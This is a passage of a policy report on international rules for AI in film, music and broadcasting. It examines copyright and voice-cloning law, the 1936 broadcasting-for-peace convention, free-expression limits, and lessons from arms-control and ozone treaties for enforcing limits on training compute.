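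Courts also disagree about whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 London's High Court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, since they could reproduce them almost word for word. The cases concerned different models and national laws, and the losing side in each could appeal. But both countries belong to the same copyright treaties, which did not settle the question for either court.

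These differences matter because a developer can choose where to train. If it copies a French screenplay on a server in Japan, the Berne Convention entitles the writer to protection under Japanese law, not French law. IFCCD wants governments to rule out copyright exceptions for AI training and to make developers disclose what they used, so that authors can license their works and be paid. If only some countries did this, developers could move their training elsewhere.

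A strict licensing rule would also affect cultural projects that nobody wants to stop. Our translation model for a minority language needs 20 billion tokens of text. At 100,000 tokens a book, that is 200,000 books, more than many small languages have. Its makers would also have to gather newspapers, websites and subtitles, which have thousands of owners, some of them untraceable. Clearing the rights could take years, although one chip could train the model in about a day and a half. For this model, such a rule could be a bigger obstacle than the draft treaties against superintelligence, which would allow it to be trained.

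### Imitated style and cloned voices

The treaties clearly do not require countries to protect style. Article 9 of TRIPS protects expressions but not ideas, procedures or methods, and the WIPO Copyright Treaty has almost the same rule. A studio may ask a model for a thriller in the style of a living novelist, just as human writers have always imitated each other, provided the result does not copy the novelist's text or other protected material. A country could give authors more protection than the treaties require, but few people would want a law that gave the first director to use a film style ownership of it.

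This limits what copyright can do for people who lose work to AI. IFCCD cites a forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' royalty-collecting societies, that AI will put 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC has an obvious interest in a high number. Its forecast also combines the fees creators don't receive when companies train on their works with the sales they lose when customers choose AI-generated material. A licensing rule could recover some of the fees, but it would not recover sales lost to AI-generated songs that don't copy existing ones.

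Legal protection for voices is split between copyright and other areas of law. WIPO's 1996 treaty on performances gives singers and other performers rights over sound recordings of their work, and its 2012 Beijing Treaty extends similar rights to performances in films. A company that copies an actor's recorded scenes to train a voice model is copying a protected performance and may need permission. However, the Beijing Treaty lets countries give these rights to the producer once the actor agrees to be filmed, unless their contract provides otherwise. In a country that does this, a studio might already hold the recording rights it needs to clone its lead actor's voice from an old film.

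The clone's new sentences are harder to cover. The actor never spoke them, so nobody has copied a performance in the ordinary sense. The actor keeps a right under the Beijing Treaty to object to distortions that damage their reputation, but only distortions of performances they actually gave. The politician in the fake Slovak recording was not performing a literary or artistic work, so the performers' treaties probably offered no protection.

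National laws fill some of this gap. In 1988 an American appeal court let the singer Bette Midler sue the car-maker Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that protects people's voices against AI copies. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. But if an actor's clone appears on a website run from a country without such laws, the actor may have nobody to sue there.

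WIPO would be the natural place to negotiate a common rule, but it has not begun to. It published a paper on the main questions about AI and intellectual property in 2020. By November 2025 it had held eleven public discussions, which IFCCD describes as technically rich but without any negotiation between governments. WIPO then planned to launch the AI Infrastructure Interchange, a forum where creators and developers could work on practical tools, such as ways to identify and license works. The forum does not set legal standards.

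A copyright treaty can guarantee beneficial uses as well as restrict harmful ones. The Marrakesh Treaty, which WIPO's members adopted in 2013, requires countries to let blind people and organisations that serve them make accessible copies of books without the copyright owner's permission, and to let those copies cross borders. A similar treaty could require exceptions for training translation models in small languages or for restoring damaged recordings, with payment where the owner can be found. The process would still be slow. Governments failed to agree on a treaty for film performers in 2000 and adopted one in Beijing in 2012, but it didn't have enough ratifications to take effect until 2020.

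## Have states ever regulated a cultural medium by treaty for the sake of peace?

States have done this at least once. A League of Nations convention, signed by 28 states in September 1936, required governments to stop radio broadcasts that incited war or unrest and to have false reports corrected. The convention is still in force, but Germany, Italy and Japan never joined, and four Western countries left in the 1980s. A later attempt to control satellite television produced only a resolution.

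### Cinema in a disarmament treaty

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, regarded newspapers, films and radio as part of disarmament. Its diplomats spoke of "moral disarmament" because they believed governments would not give up their weapons while their peoples hated one another. *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986) describes a Polish memorandum of 1931 that applied the idea to the press, education, broadcasting, theatre and cinema. Poland suggested punishing those responsible for false reports and creating an international tribunal to discipline journalists.

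The World Disarmament Conference took up the subject in 1932. By November 1933 one of its committees had drafted four articles on education, broadcasting, cinema and intellectual cooperation, which it meant to insert in the treaty limiting armaments. The idea of putting cultural clauses in an arms-control agreement is therefore at least that old. The committee left the press for later, and Nordenstreng and Seppä think it never properly returned to the matter. Newspapers guarded their independence, and national press laws differed so much that another League committee had already dropped a Swedish clause on suppressing propaganda in a crisis. The conference then failed to limit arms at all, and the cultural articles never took effect.

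Work on radio continued separately. Governments owned stations or licensed them, which presumably made it easier to promise what the stations would broadcast.

### The 1936 convention

The League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937) places duties on governments. These duties extend beyond news, so a radio play could also break the rules. Article 1 requires each party to stop broadcasts that harm international understanding by inciting people to act against a party's internal order or security. Article 2 covers incitement to war against another party. Article 3 requires governments to stop false statements likely to harm international understanding if the people responsible knew, or ought to have known, that the statements were false. Article 4 requires governments to ensure that stations verify their news about international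 relations, especially in a crisis.

Suppose a French station had announced in the summer of 1939 that Swiss troops had crossed the border. France would have had to stop the broadcast if the station's editors had invented the story. If a news agency had misled them, France would still have had to make sure they broadcast a correction as soon as possible.

Only Article 5 promotes culture. A party must, on request, give the others information that would help their stations explain that party's civilisation and way of life.

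A government had to issue instructions to its own stations and put suitable clauses in the charters or licences of independent ones. If two parties disagreed and diplomacy failed, they had to use any dispute procedure they had already agreed on. If they had none, the case went to arbitration or to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which never decided a case under the convention. The convention set no penalties and created no inspectorate, but inspectors were hardly needed because anyone with a good receiver could hear a foreign station. Compliance was therefore far easier to check than it would be under an AI agreement, but it was hard to agree on what counted as a falsehood or an incitement.

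Several governments did not trust the procedure. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts. Spain, two months into its civil war, reserved the right, if the procedure was too slow, to use "all possible means" against propaganda that threatened its internal order. The Soviet Union reserved any right it had to retaliate while a dispute was pending, and denied that it owed formal obligations to states with which it had no diplomatic relations.

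The convention entered into force in April 1938. The ratification record in the United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* shows that 20 countries, including Britain, France, India and Brazil, had joined by the outbreak of war in September 1939. The League had invited Germany, Japan and the United States to the conference, but they did not take part, according to a US State Department report of November 1982 in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc*. New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald reported in *Influence of Radio* (1936) that Italy's delegation was prominent in the discussions until Rome withdrew it, and that Hungary did not sign.

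Italy could therefore continue its Arabic broadcasts from Bari, which attacked British rule in the Middle East. In July 1937 a member of parliament asked whether the convention would stop Britain from answering such broadcasts. The minister, Viscount Cranborne, replied that it did not prohibit broadcasts in foreign languages, and that Articles 3 and 4 left "the right of propaganda" alone and prohibited only factual falsehoods (Hansard, 1937). The BBC started its own Arabic service six months later. The convention may have restrained some of the countries that joined, but on the whole they were not the ones preparing to attack their neighbours.

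The conference lasted only a week, but its concerns went beyond incitement to war. According to the report in the Reagan Library, it also recommended, outside the treaty itself, that parties consider the effect of broadcasts that might offend other peoples' national, political, religious or social sentiments.

### Why four Western states left

The United Nations inherited the convention and tried in the 1950s to update it with a protocol, but few governments were interested. In September 1982, the Soviet Union suddenly decided to ratify. State Department analysts suspected that Moscow wanted to accuse Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, American-funded stations that broadcast to communist countries, of violating the convention. The accusation would also give Moscow an excuse to keep jamming Western radio.

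The Soviet Union ratified the convention with a reservation that no dispute could go to arbitration or a court unless all sides consented. It also claimed the right to take any measures to protect its interests, even against actions that did not breach the convention. Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany joined in 1984 and also rejected compulsory settlement of disputes. Britain refused to accept the Soviet, Hungarian and East German reservations.

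In October 1982 the Netherlands gave notice that it was leaving the convention, followed by France in April 1984, Australia in May 1985 and Britain in July 1985. The United Nations records a reason only for France, which explained that its 1982 broadcasting law did not appear compatible with the convention. That law had ended the state's monopoly on broadcasting, and a government with less control over stations is less able to promise what they will transmit.

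The timing suggests that the other three did not want to give Moscow an argument against Western stations. Two months before Britain left, a minister was still complaining in Parliament about Soviet jamming of the BBC (Hansard, 1985). But the Dutch notice came less than three weeks after the Soviet decision, which would be fast for a foreign ministry, so the Dutch may have planned to leave anyway.

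Twenty-nine states are still parties to the convention, including Russia and Finland. If Finland complained about a Russian broadcast, no court could hear the case under the convention without Russia's agreement.

### Satellite television and prior consent

Satellites that beam television directly into homes revived the argument. Governments could fairly easily control foreign television that came through a ground station, but not broadcasts that viewers received on their own dishes. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a convention requiring the receiving state's consent. Many developing countries also wanted prior consent because they feared foreign programmes and advertising would swamp their own. The United States objected that this would give every government a veto over what its people watched. It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the exchange of information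 "regardless of frontiers".

The UN's space committee, which normally works by consensus, failed to agree on rules for direct satellite television broadcasts to other countries after ten years of talks. On 10 December 1982 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 37/92 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against it. The resolution calls on a state planning such a service to notify the countries it is meant for and consult any that ask. The service should then begin only on the basis of "agreements and/or arrangements" that conform to international telecommunications rules. The text does not mention consent, but its opponents thought that requiring agreement amounted to requiring consent.

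The resolution had little effect. It was not binding, and several countries with the technology to run such services had voted against it. Satellite channels spread across Europe and Asia in the 1990s. Iran banned satellite dishes in 1995, but many households kept theirs, just as people could keep an open-weight model after a ban.

A less ambitious rule has lasted better. Binding regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, require designers of television satellites to limit the signal over other countries as far as practicable, unless those countries have agreed to it. Engineers can measure the strength of a signal without watching the programme. By contrast, a 1989 Council of Europe convention obliges its parties to let in one another's channels if they meet common minimum standards, including a ban on programmes likely to incite racial hatred.

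### What human-rights law allows

States that negotiate an AI agreement today have obligations that the League's members did not. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, explicitly including art, across borders and through any medium. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

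- **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what they may do, without giving officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity.** The restriction must actually be needed for that aim and go no further than it has to. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, expects a government to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

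By contrast, Article 20 of the covenant requires states to prohibit by law "any propaganda for war" and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Human Rights Committee holds that these bans must also pass the tests in Article 19.

Nobody has settled what propaganda for war includes. Richter (2024), in *International Legal Responses to "Propaganda for War" in Modern Warfare*, sets out the committee's view that the ban covers propaganda which threatens or results in aggression, but not advocacy of self-defence or self-determination as the UN Charter allows them. Whether the ban covers a country's own war films could therefore depend on who started the war. A UN expert on free expression thinks the ban applies only to inciting a war, not to propaganda during one, but Richter finds no basis for that limit in the committee's text.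 At least a dozen Western states, including Britain and the United States, made reservations to the ban, often because they thought it could limit free speech.

Article 15 of the companion International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to take part in cultural life and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also protects authors' interests in their works and requires states to respect the freedom needed for creative activity. A country that banned all AI dubbing would have to explain how the ban was compatible with those rights, as would one that let companies copy its screenwriters' work without payment. The covenant allows limits set by law, as long as they respect the nature of the right and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society.

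These covenants would restrain many governments, but they would not apply equally to China and the United States, the two that matter most to an AI agreement. China has signed but never ratified the covenant containing Article 19, and the United States has never ratified the one containing Article 15.

### Would an agency become a censor?

The argument that an international agency with power over cultural AI would turn into a censor has five premises:

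1. The harm in a film or recording lies mostly in what it means to its audience. An agency could not measure that as it measures plutonium, so it would have to judge content.
2. Models produce far more material than people could review, so the agency would rely on broad rules and automatic filters, which would catch satire and fiction too.
3. Governments would control the agency, and many of them already censor culture at home.
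4. A few companies supply most commercial models, so one decision could change what people are able to make in every country.
5. A state could contest the agency's decision, but a screenwriter could not.

If all this is right, the agency would suppress legitimate work even if its founders only wanted to prevent war.

There is precedent for the worry about governments. Richter writes that the Soviet Union and other socialist states passed laws "on the protection of peace" in 1950 and 1951, officially to outlaw war propaganda. The definitions were vague, and governments generally used the laws to block Western reporting and punish dissidents. The concern that a screenwriter could not appeal is easier to address, because a treaty can give individuals access to a court, as the European Convention on Human Rights does. But the states that censor most would be the least likely to accept this.

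The argument depends mainly on its first premise. An agency that counted chips would not have to judge content, and deciding whether a performer had consented would require much less judgement than deciding whether a film was harmful.

Those who want common rules reply that AI has made deception and incitement easy. One person can now make thousands of convincing fake recordings in dozens of languages, when even one used to require an impressionist and a studio. The maker, the company that hosts the recordings and the victims may be in three different countries, so the victims' own courts may have no power over the maker or the host. If only some countries ban a practice, the people behind it can move to one that allows it. On this view, national laws cannot control these harms without a common minimum standard.

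Incitement through a mass medium can kill. In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to murder Tutsi, and an international tribunal later convicted one of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, of inciting genocide. But RTLM was a domestic station whose backers included people close to the government, so it is weak evidence that incitement is a cross-border problem. The evidence on political deception, such as the Slovak recording, is weaker still.

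The reply is also a better argument for common rules than for an agency. States can agree on what counts as an offence and leave the cases to national courts, as they did in the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. They can also answer falsehoods instead of removing them. Under a little-used UN convention of 1953, a state that objects to a foreign news report can send a correction, and the government that receives it must pass it to the news media, which do not have to publish it.

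### Labels, cloned voices and "destabilising" content

A duty to label synthetic media would do little damage to free expression. A treaty could define the duty fairly precisely, for example by limiting it to images and voices that an ordinary viewer would take for real, and the work itself would remain available. Our studio could put a line in the credits of its dubbed films. The danger is that a label could identify the user. In 2024 Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that the government could not identify and arrest the real ones. A label that said only "synthetic" would not have harmed them, but one that identified the user might have led to their imprisonment. Labels are much less useful against deception, because fraudsters will leave them off.

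A ban on cloning voices without consent would address more of the harm. It would protect other people's rights, which is a permitted reason to restrict expression under Article 19. It would also have covered the Slovak recording without anyone having to rule on whether vote-rigging had taken place. Article 3 of the 1936 convention, by contrast, applies only to false statements, so someone has to establish the facts first. But an absolute ban would go too far. A politician could use it to stop an obvious parody, and it might prevent a documentary-maker from recreating the voice of someone who died in 1920 and left no heirs. A narrower ban on deceptive or commercial copies would be more likely to pass the necessity test. An agreement would then help mainly by obliging countries to act on one another's complaints.

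A ban on "destabilising" content would very likely fail the test of legality, because nobody could know in advance what it prohibited. National security is a legitimate aim, but "destabilising" also covers a strike song, a report on corruption or an exiled broadcaster's drama about life under the government that expelled it. The phrase "internal order" in the 1936 convention is vague in the same way. Shared rules against incitement to violence would meet most of the legitimate concern, and Article 20 already requires some of them. In 2014 North Korea complained to the UN that The Interview, an American comedy about a plot to kill its leader, was an act of war. Under a treaty against destabilising content, North Korea could have demanded that the United States stop the film.

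## What do existing treaties suggest about enforcement?

To enforce a treaty, somebody has to detect a breach, a body that members accept has to judge it, states have to respond, and the treaty has to keep members from withdrawing. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have a mixed record of detecting breaches, and states have responded poorly whenever a powerful state protected the offender. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has done much better, mainly because compliance costs little and members benefit from belonging. Enforcing an AI agreement against a studio that copied a voice would be more like enforcing the Montreal Protocol, while enforcing it against a great power that hid a training run would be more like enforcing the weapons treaties.

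### Detecting a breach

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the secret Soviet programme shows how long a breach can last when nobody has the right to look for it. The Soviet Union expanded the programme around when the convention took effect in 1975. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

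The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, about 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Russia then let British and American experts visit some civilian sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s and it never opened its military laboratories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, blames the convention's lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports.

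IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to count the declared reactor fuel, and they found it there. Some of the secret work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

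Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give it up and let inspectors go almost anywhere. A defector described the giant magnets that Iraq used to enrich uranium, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in breach the next month, about nine years after the enrichment work began. Inspectors then dismantled the programme, and American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no sign that Iraq had restarted it. But ending the programme took a military defeat, inspections that no government would accept voluntarily, and sanctions that impoverished ordinary Iraqis.

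The agency's members changed its rules after the discovery. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could ask to inspect undeclared sites. It also told states to submit the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, followed in 1997, six years after the discovery. States could still decline it. Negotiators who left an inspection power out of an AI agreement might wait at least as long to add it.

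### Judging a breach

In Syria, it was clear without inspections that people had been gassed. Sarin killed hundreds near Damascus in August 2013, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international mission had shipped out of the country by June 2014. The removal was a success, but Syria had not declared everything. Its forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

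Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has been difficult to establish who carried out an attack. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could at first determine only whether a chemical weapon had been used. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint body with the OPCW to identify those responsible. Less than seven months after the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, the joint body blamed the Syrian government. Within weeks, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the body's mandate.

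In 2018 the OPCW's members got round the veto by voting, against Russia's wishes, to let the organisation's own staff name culprits. In 2020 those staff blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that harsher measures still failed in the Security Council. The United States had fired missiles at Syrian military and chemical sites in 2017 and 2018, the second time with Britain and France, without the Council's approval. Inspectors got much freer access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024 and its successors invited them in.

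The IAEA took longer to judge Iran. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002, and from 2019 the agency was asking about uranium particles at several other undeclared sites. Its Board reached a verdict on 12 June 2025. According to the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), three of the sites were part of an organised programme that ended in the early 2000s, and Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of them until 2018. Iran then moved it, and nobody outside the country knows where.

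The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. That is enough for a breach under the agency's rules, and the Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that 19 members voted in favour, three voted against and 11 abstained. Formally reporting the breach to the Security Council took a separate vote, which the Board held only in September 2026. The process lasted more than seven years from the first questions, although the agency aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month.

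### Iran after the verdict

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined the attack. Iran treats the finding and the attack as connected, though the timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months.

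The strikes lasted until 24 June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to the Director General's report of September 2025. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily. They have since seen sites that were not bombed, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none of the bombed enrichment plants.

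They also lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The agency's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock amounts to roughly:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but the agency cannot check.

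The UN sanctions on Iran returned through a "snapback" clause in the resolution that had lifted them. The Security Council had lifted them under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear work. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but they couldn't veto the snapback because it needed no vote to restore the old ones.

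The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, but it did not bring the inspectors back. Iran and the agency had signed a plan in Cairo that September to resume inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the plan in November, after the Board passed another critical resolution. Nobody can separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the bombing. Iran also had a reason to doubt that compliance would benefit it. The United States had left the 2015 deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying at the time.

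In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable", according to IAEA (2026). A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February, and the heaviest fighting wound down in April without a settlement. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a think tank on conflict, called this "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can block any new penalty. By mid-November the agency still could not rule out that material had been diverted, but that is not evidence of a bomb. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing the bombed plants, according to the newspaper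 Asharq Al-Awsat.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which inspectors have no power to do, but it left other governments knowing less about the uranium than before. It also let Iran argue that inspectors collect targets for another country's air force, and any state under inspection might make the same argument. Lamberth and Scharre cite research that treats this as a basic obstacle to arms control, because the openness that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. A register that showed inspectors where AI data centres are would also give their locations to anyone planning to bomb them.

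### Keeping members in

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain what those events are, but no other member has to agree.

North Korea used this article after inspectors caught it. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not allow full inspections until 1992. Within months, samples showed that it had separated plutonium more than the one time it had declared, starting about three years earlier. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. The Board found it in breach in April, so both detection and judgement had worked well.

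North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it took effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for about eight years, until the United States accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, because it counted the notice it had given in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017, despite repeated UN sanctions. In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea was still expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

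Iranian politicians are also discussing withdrawal from the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on the debate in November. The Iranian news site Tabnak reported that one member of parliament had said in October that ten withdrawal proposals were under review. To prevent this sort of exit, the draft treaties against superintelligence would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters first. A government willing to behave as North Korea did would presumably ignore that requirement too.

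States can also leave a treaty without violating it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they wanted the option of mining their frontiers. Russia had never joined. The withdrawals took effect after six months, as the treaty allows. Ukraine, already at war, declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text doesn't provide for. About 160 states remain, but the members that left were among those with the most to fear from a non-member. A country in an AI agreement might feel similarly threatened by a neighbour that was still training larger models.

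New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It let each side deploy up to 1,550 warheads and inspect the other's bases. Russia refused inspections in August 2022, the United States formally accused it of a breach five months later, and Russia suspended participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. As Wasil and colleagues recount, both countries said they would still respect the limits, but neither could check the other properly. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. If an AI agreement had a fixed term, any protection it gave to cultural uses could expire along with its limits on dangerous models.

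### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gives countries economic reasons to join. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that refused to join would lose most of its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply, and richer countries pay into a fund that covers the added cost of switching to substitutes.

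Treaty members usually offer help before they punish. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, while international donors paid to close its factories, and production stopped around the end of 2000. A government that expects help has some reason to admit that it can't comply, whereas Iraq and North Korea had strong reasons to hide their nuclear programmes.

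The Montreal Protocol's hardest test concerned CFC-11, a foam-making chemical whose production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that emissions had been rising since about 2012 and were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, higher than before. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly around two provinces, but could not determine where the rest came from.

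China's government inspected foam makers, closed illegal factories and prosecuted some of the owners. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, returning to their level before the rise. The other parties pressed for action but never formally found China in breach. Detection took about six years, slower than in North Korea but faster than in Iraq or the Soviet Union, and the response took only another one or two years.

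This was easier than arms control because foam makers had affordable substitutes, no army depended on CFC-11, and the gas spreads through air that anyone can sample. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. They contrast chemical weapons, which most states have given up, with nuclear weapons, which are more horrible but also far more useful to their owners.

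| Case | Who found the breach | How long it took | What followed | Did conduct change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | About 14 years from the convention's start | An admission in 1992 and visits to some sites | Partly. Military laboratories stayed closed. |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Post-war inspectors, with a defector's help | About 9 years | Sanctions and forced dismantling | Yes, after a lost war |
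| Syria's chemical weapons | Victims at once, then international investigators | Under 7 months to name the culprit at Khan Shaykhun | Russian vetoes, missile strikes, loss of voting rights | Partly. It gave up its declared stock, but attacks continued. |
| Iran's undeclared nuclear sites | Exiles in 2002 and inspectors from 2019 | Over 15 years for the oldest work | Air strikes, renewed UN sanctions, referral to the Security Council | For the worse. Inspectors lost most of their access. |
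| North Korea's plutonium | Inspectors | About 3 years, but months once inspections began | A deal, withdrawal, then sanctions | For about 8 years |
| New START inspections | The United States | 5 months to a formal accusation | Russian suspension, then expiry | No |
| Landmine treaty withdrawals | Nobody, as the states gave notice | Not applicable | Five states left after six months | Lawful exit, not a breach |
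| CFC-11 emissions | Atmospheric scientists | About 6 years | Chinese inspections, closures and prosecutions | Yes, by 2019 |

The table leaves out every breach that nobody has discovered, so it probably makes detection look better than it is.

### Does imperfect enforcement still work?

Wasil is sceptical about enforcement of the weapons agreements. The IAEA and the OPCW can investigate and report, but serious punishment depends on powerful states, which protect their friends and sometimes themselves. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW had not officially investigated by the time Wasil wrote that November. Powerful states can also wreck agreements that others are keeping, as the United States did with the Iran deal. Wasil expects compliance with any treaty to vary with international politics, and therefore thinks an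 AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than hold back advanced AI forever.

Others think the record is better than this. Scharre and Lamberth note that almost every arms-control agreement has been violated, but that a partly successful one can still reduce harm. In 2023, Afina and Lewis credited the IAEA with helping to reverse every breach it had discovered, "including thus far in Iran", except North Korea's. Events since June 2025 have made their claim about Iran out of date.

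The number of nuclear-armed states is better evidence. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Five had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Of the more than 180 countries that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea went on to build them. Inspections are not the only reason, since American pressure did much to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and many countries never wanted a bomb. But this is still a good record for a treaty with such weak penalties.

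The Non-Proliferation Treaty's approach to enforcement may not transfer to AI, because the treaty mainly restrains countries that don't have nuclear weapons. A ceiling on training compute would have to restrain the United States and China, which already lead in AI. The American nuclear arms treaties with Moscow are a closer precedent. They held for long periods because each side monitored the other and expected it to respond to a breach with one of its own, but that monitoring can stop quickly, as it did under New START.

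How much failure is acceptable also depends on an agreement's purpose. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years. People who think a single superintelligence could end humanity cannot accept even one violator among 180 countries, but a rule on cloned voices would be very successful if it worked 90% of the time.

### A training run, a secret project and a copied voice

If a private company started a training run above a treaty's limit, the nearest precedent would be the illegal production of CFC-11, where the offenders were also companies and their own government had to stop them. But a training run may last only weeks or months, and the IAEA's Board took six years to reach a verdict on Iran. A national regulator would therefore need the power to halt a run before any dispute about it is resolved.

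*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting tax: employers can withhold it from wages in advance, or the authorities can pursue the debt later. It argues that AI rules should rely heavily on the first method, with licensed chips and built-in limits that would stop a forbidden run before it began. The hardware is not ready, but the reasoning is sound. A government can end a foam factory's emissions by closing it. If it fines a company for a finished model and orders it to delete the weights, nobody can prove that no copy survives.

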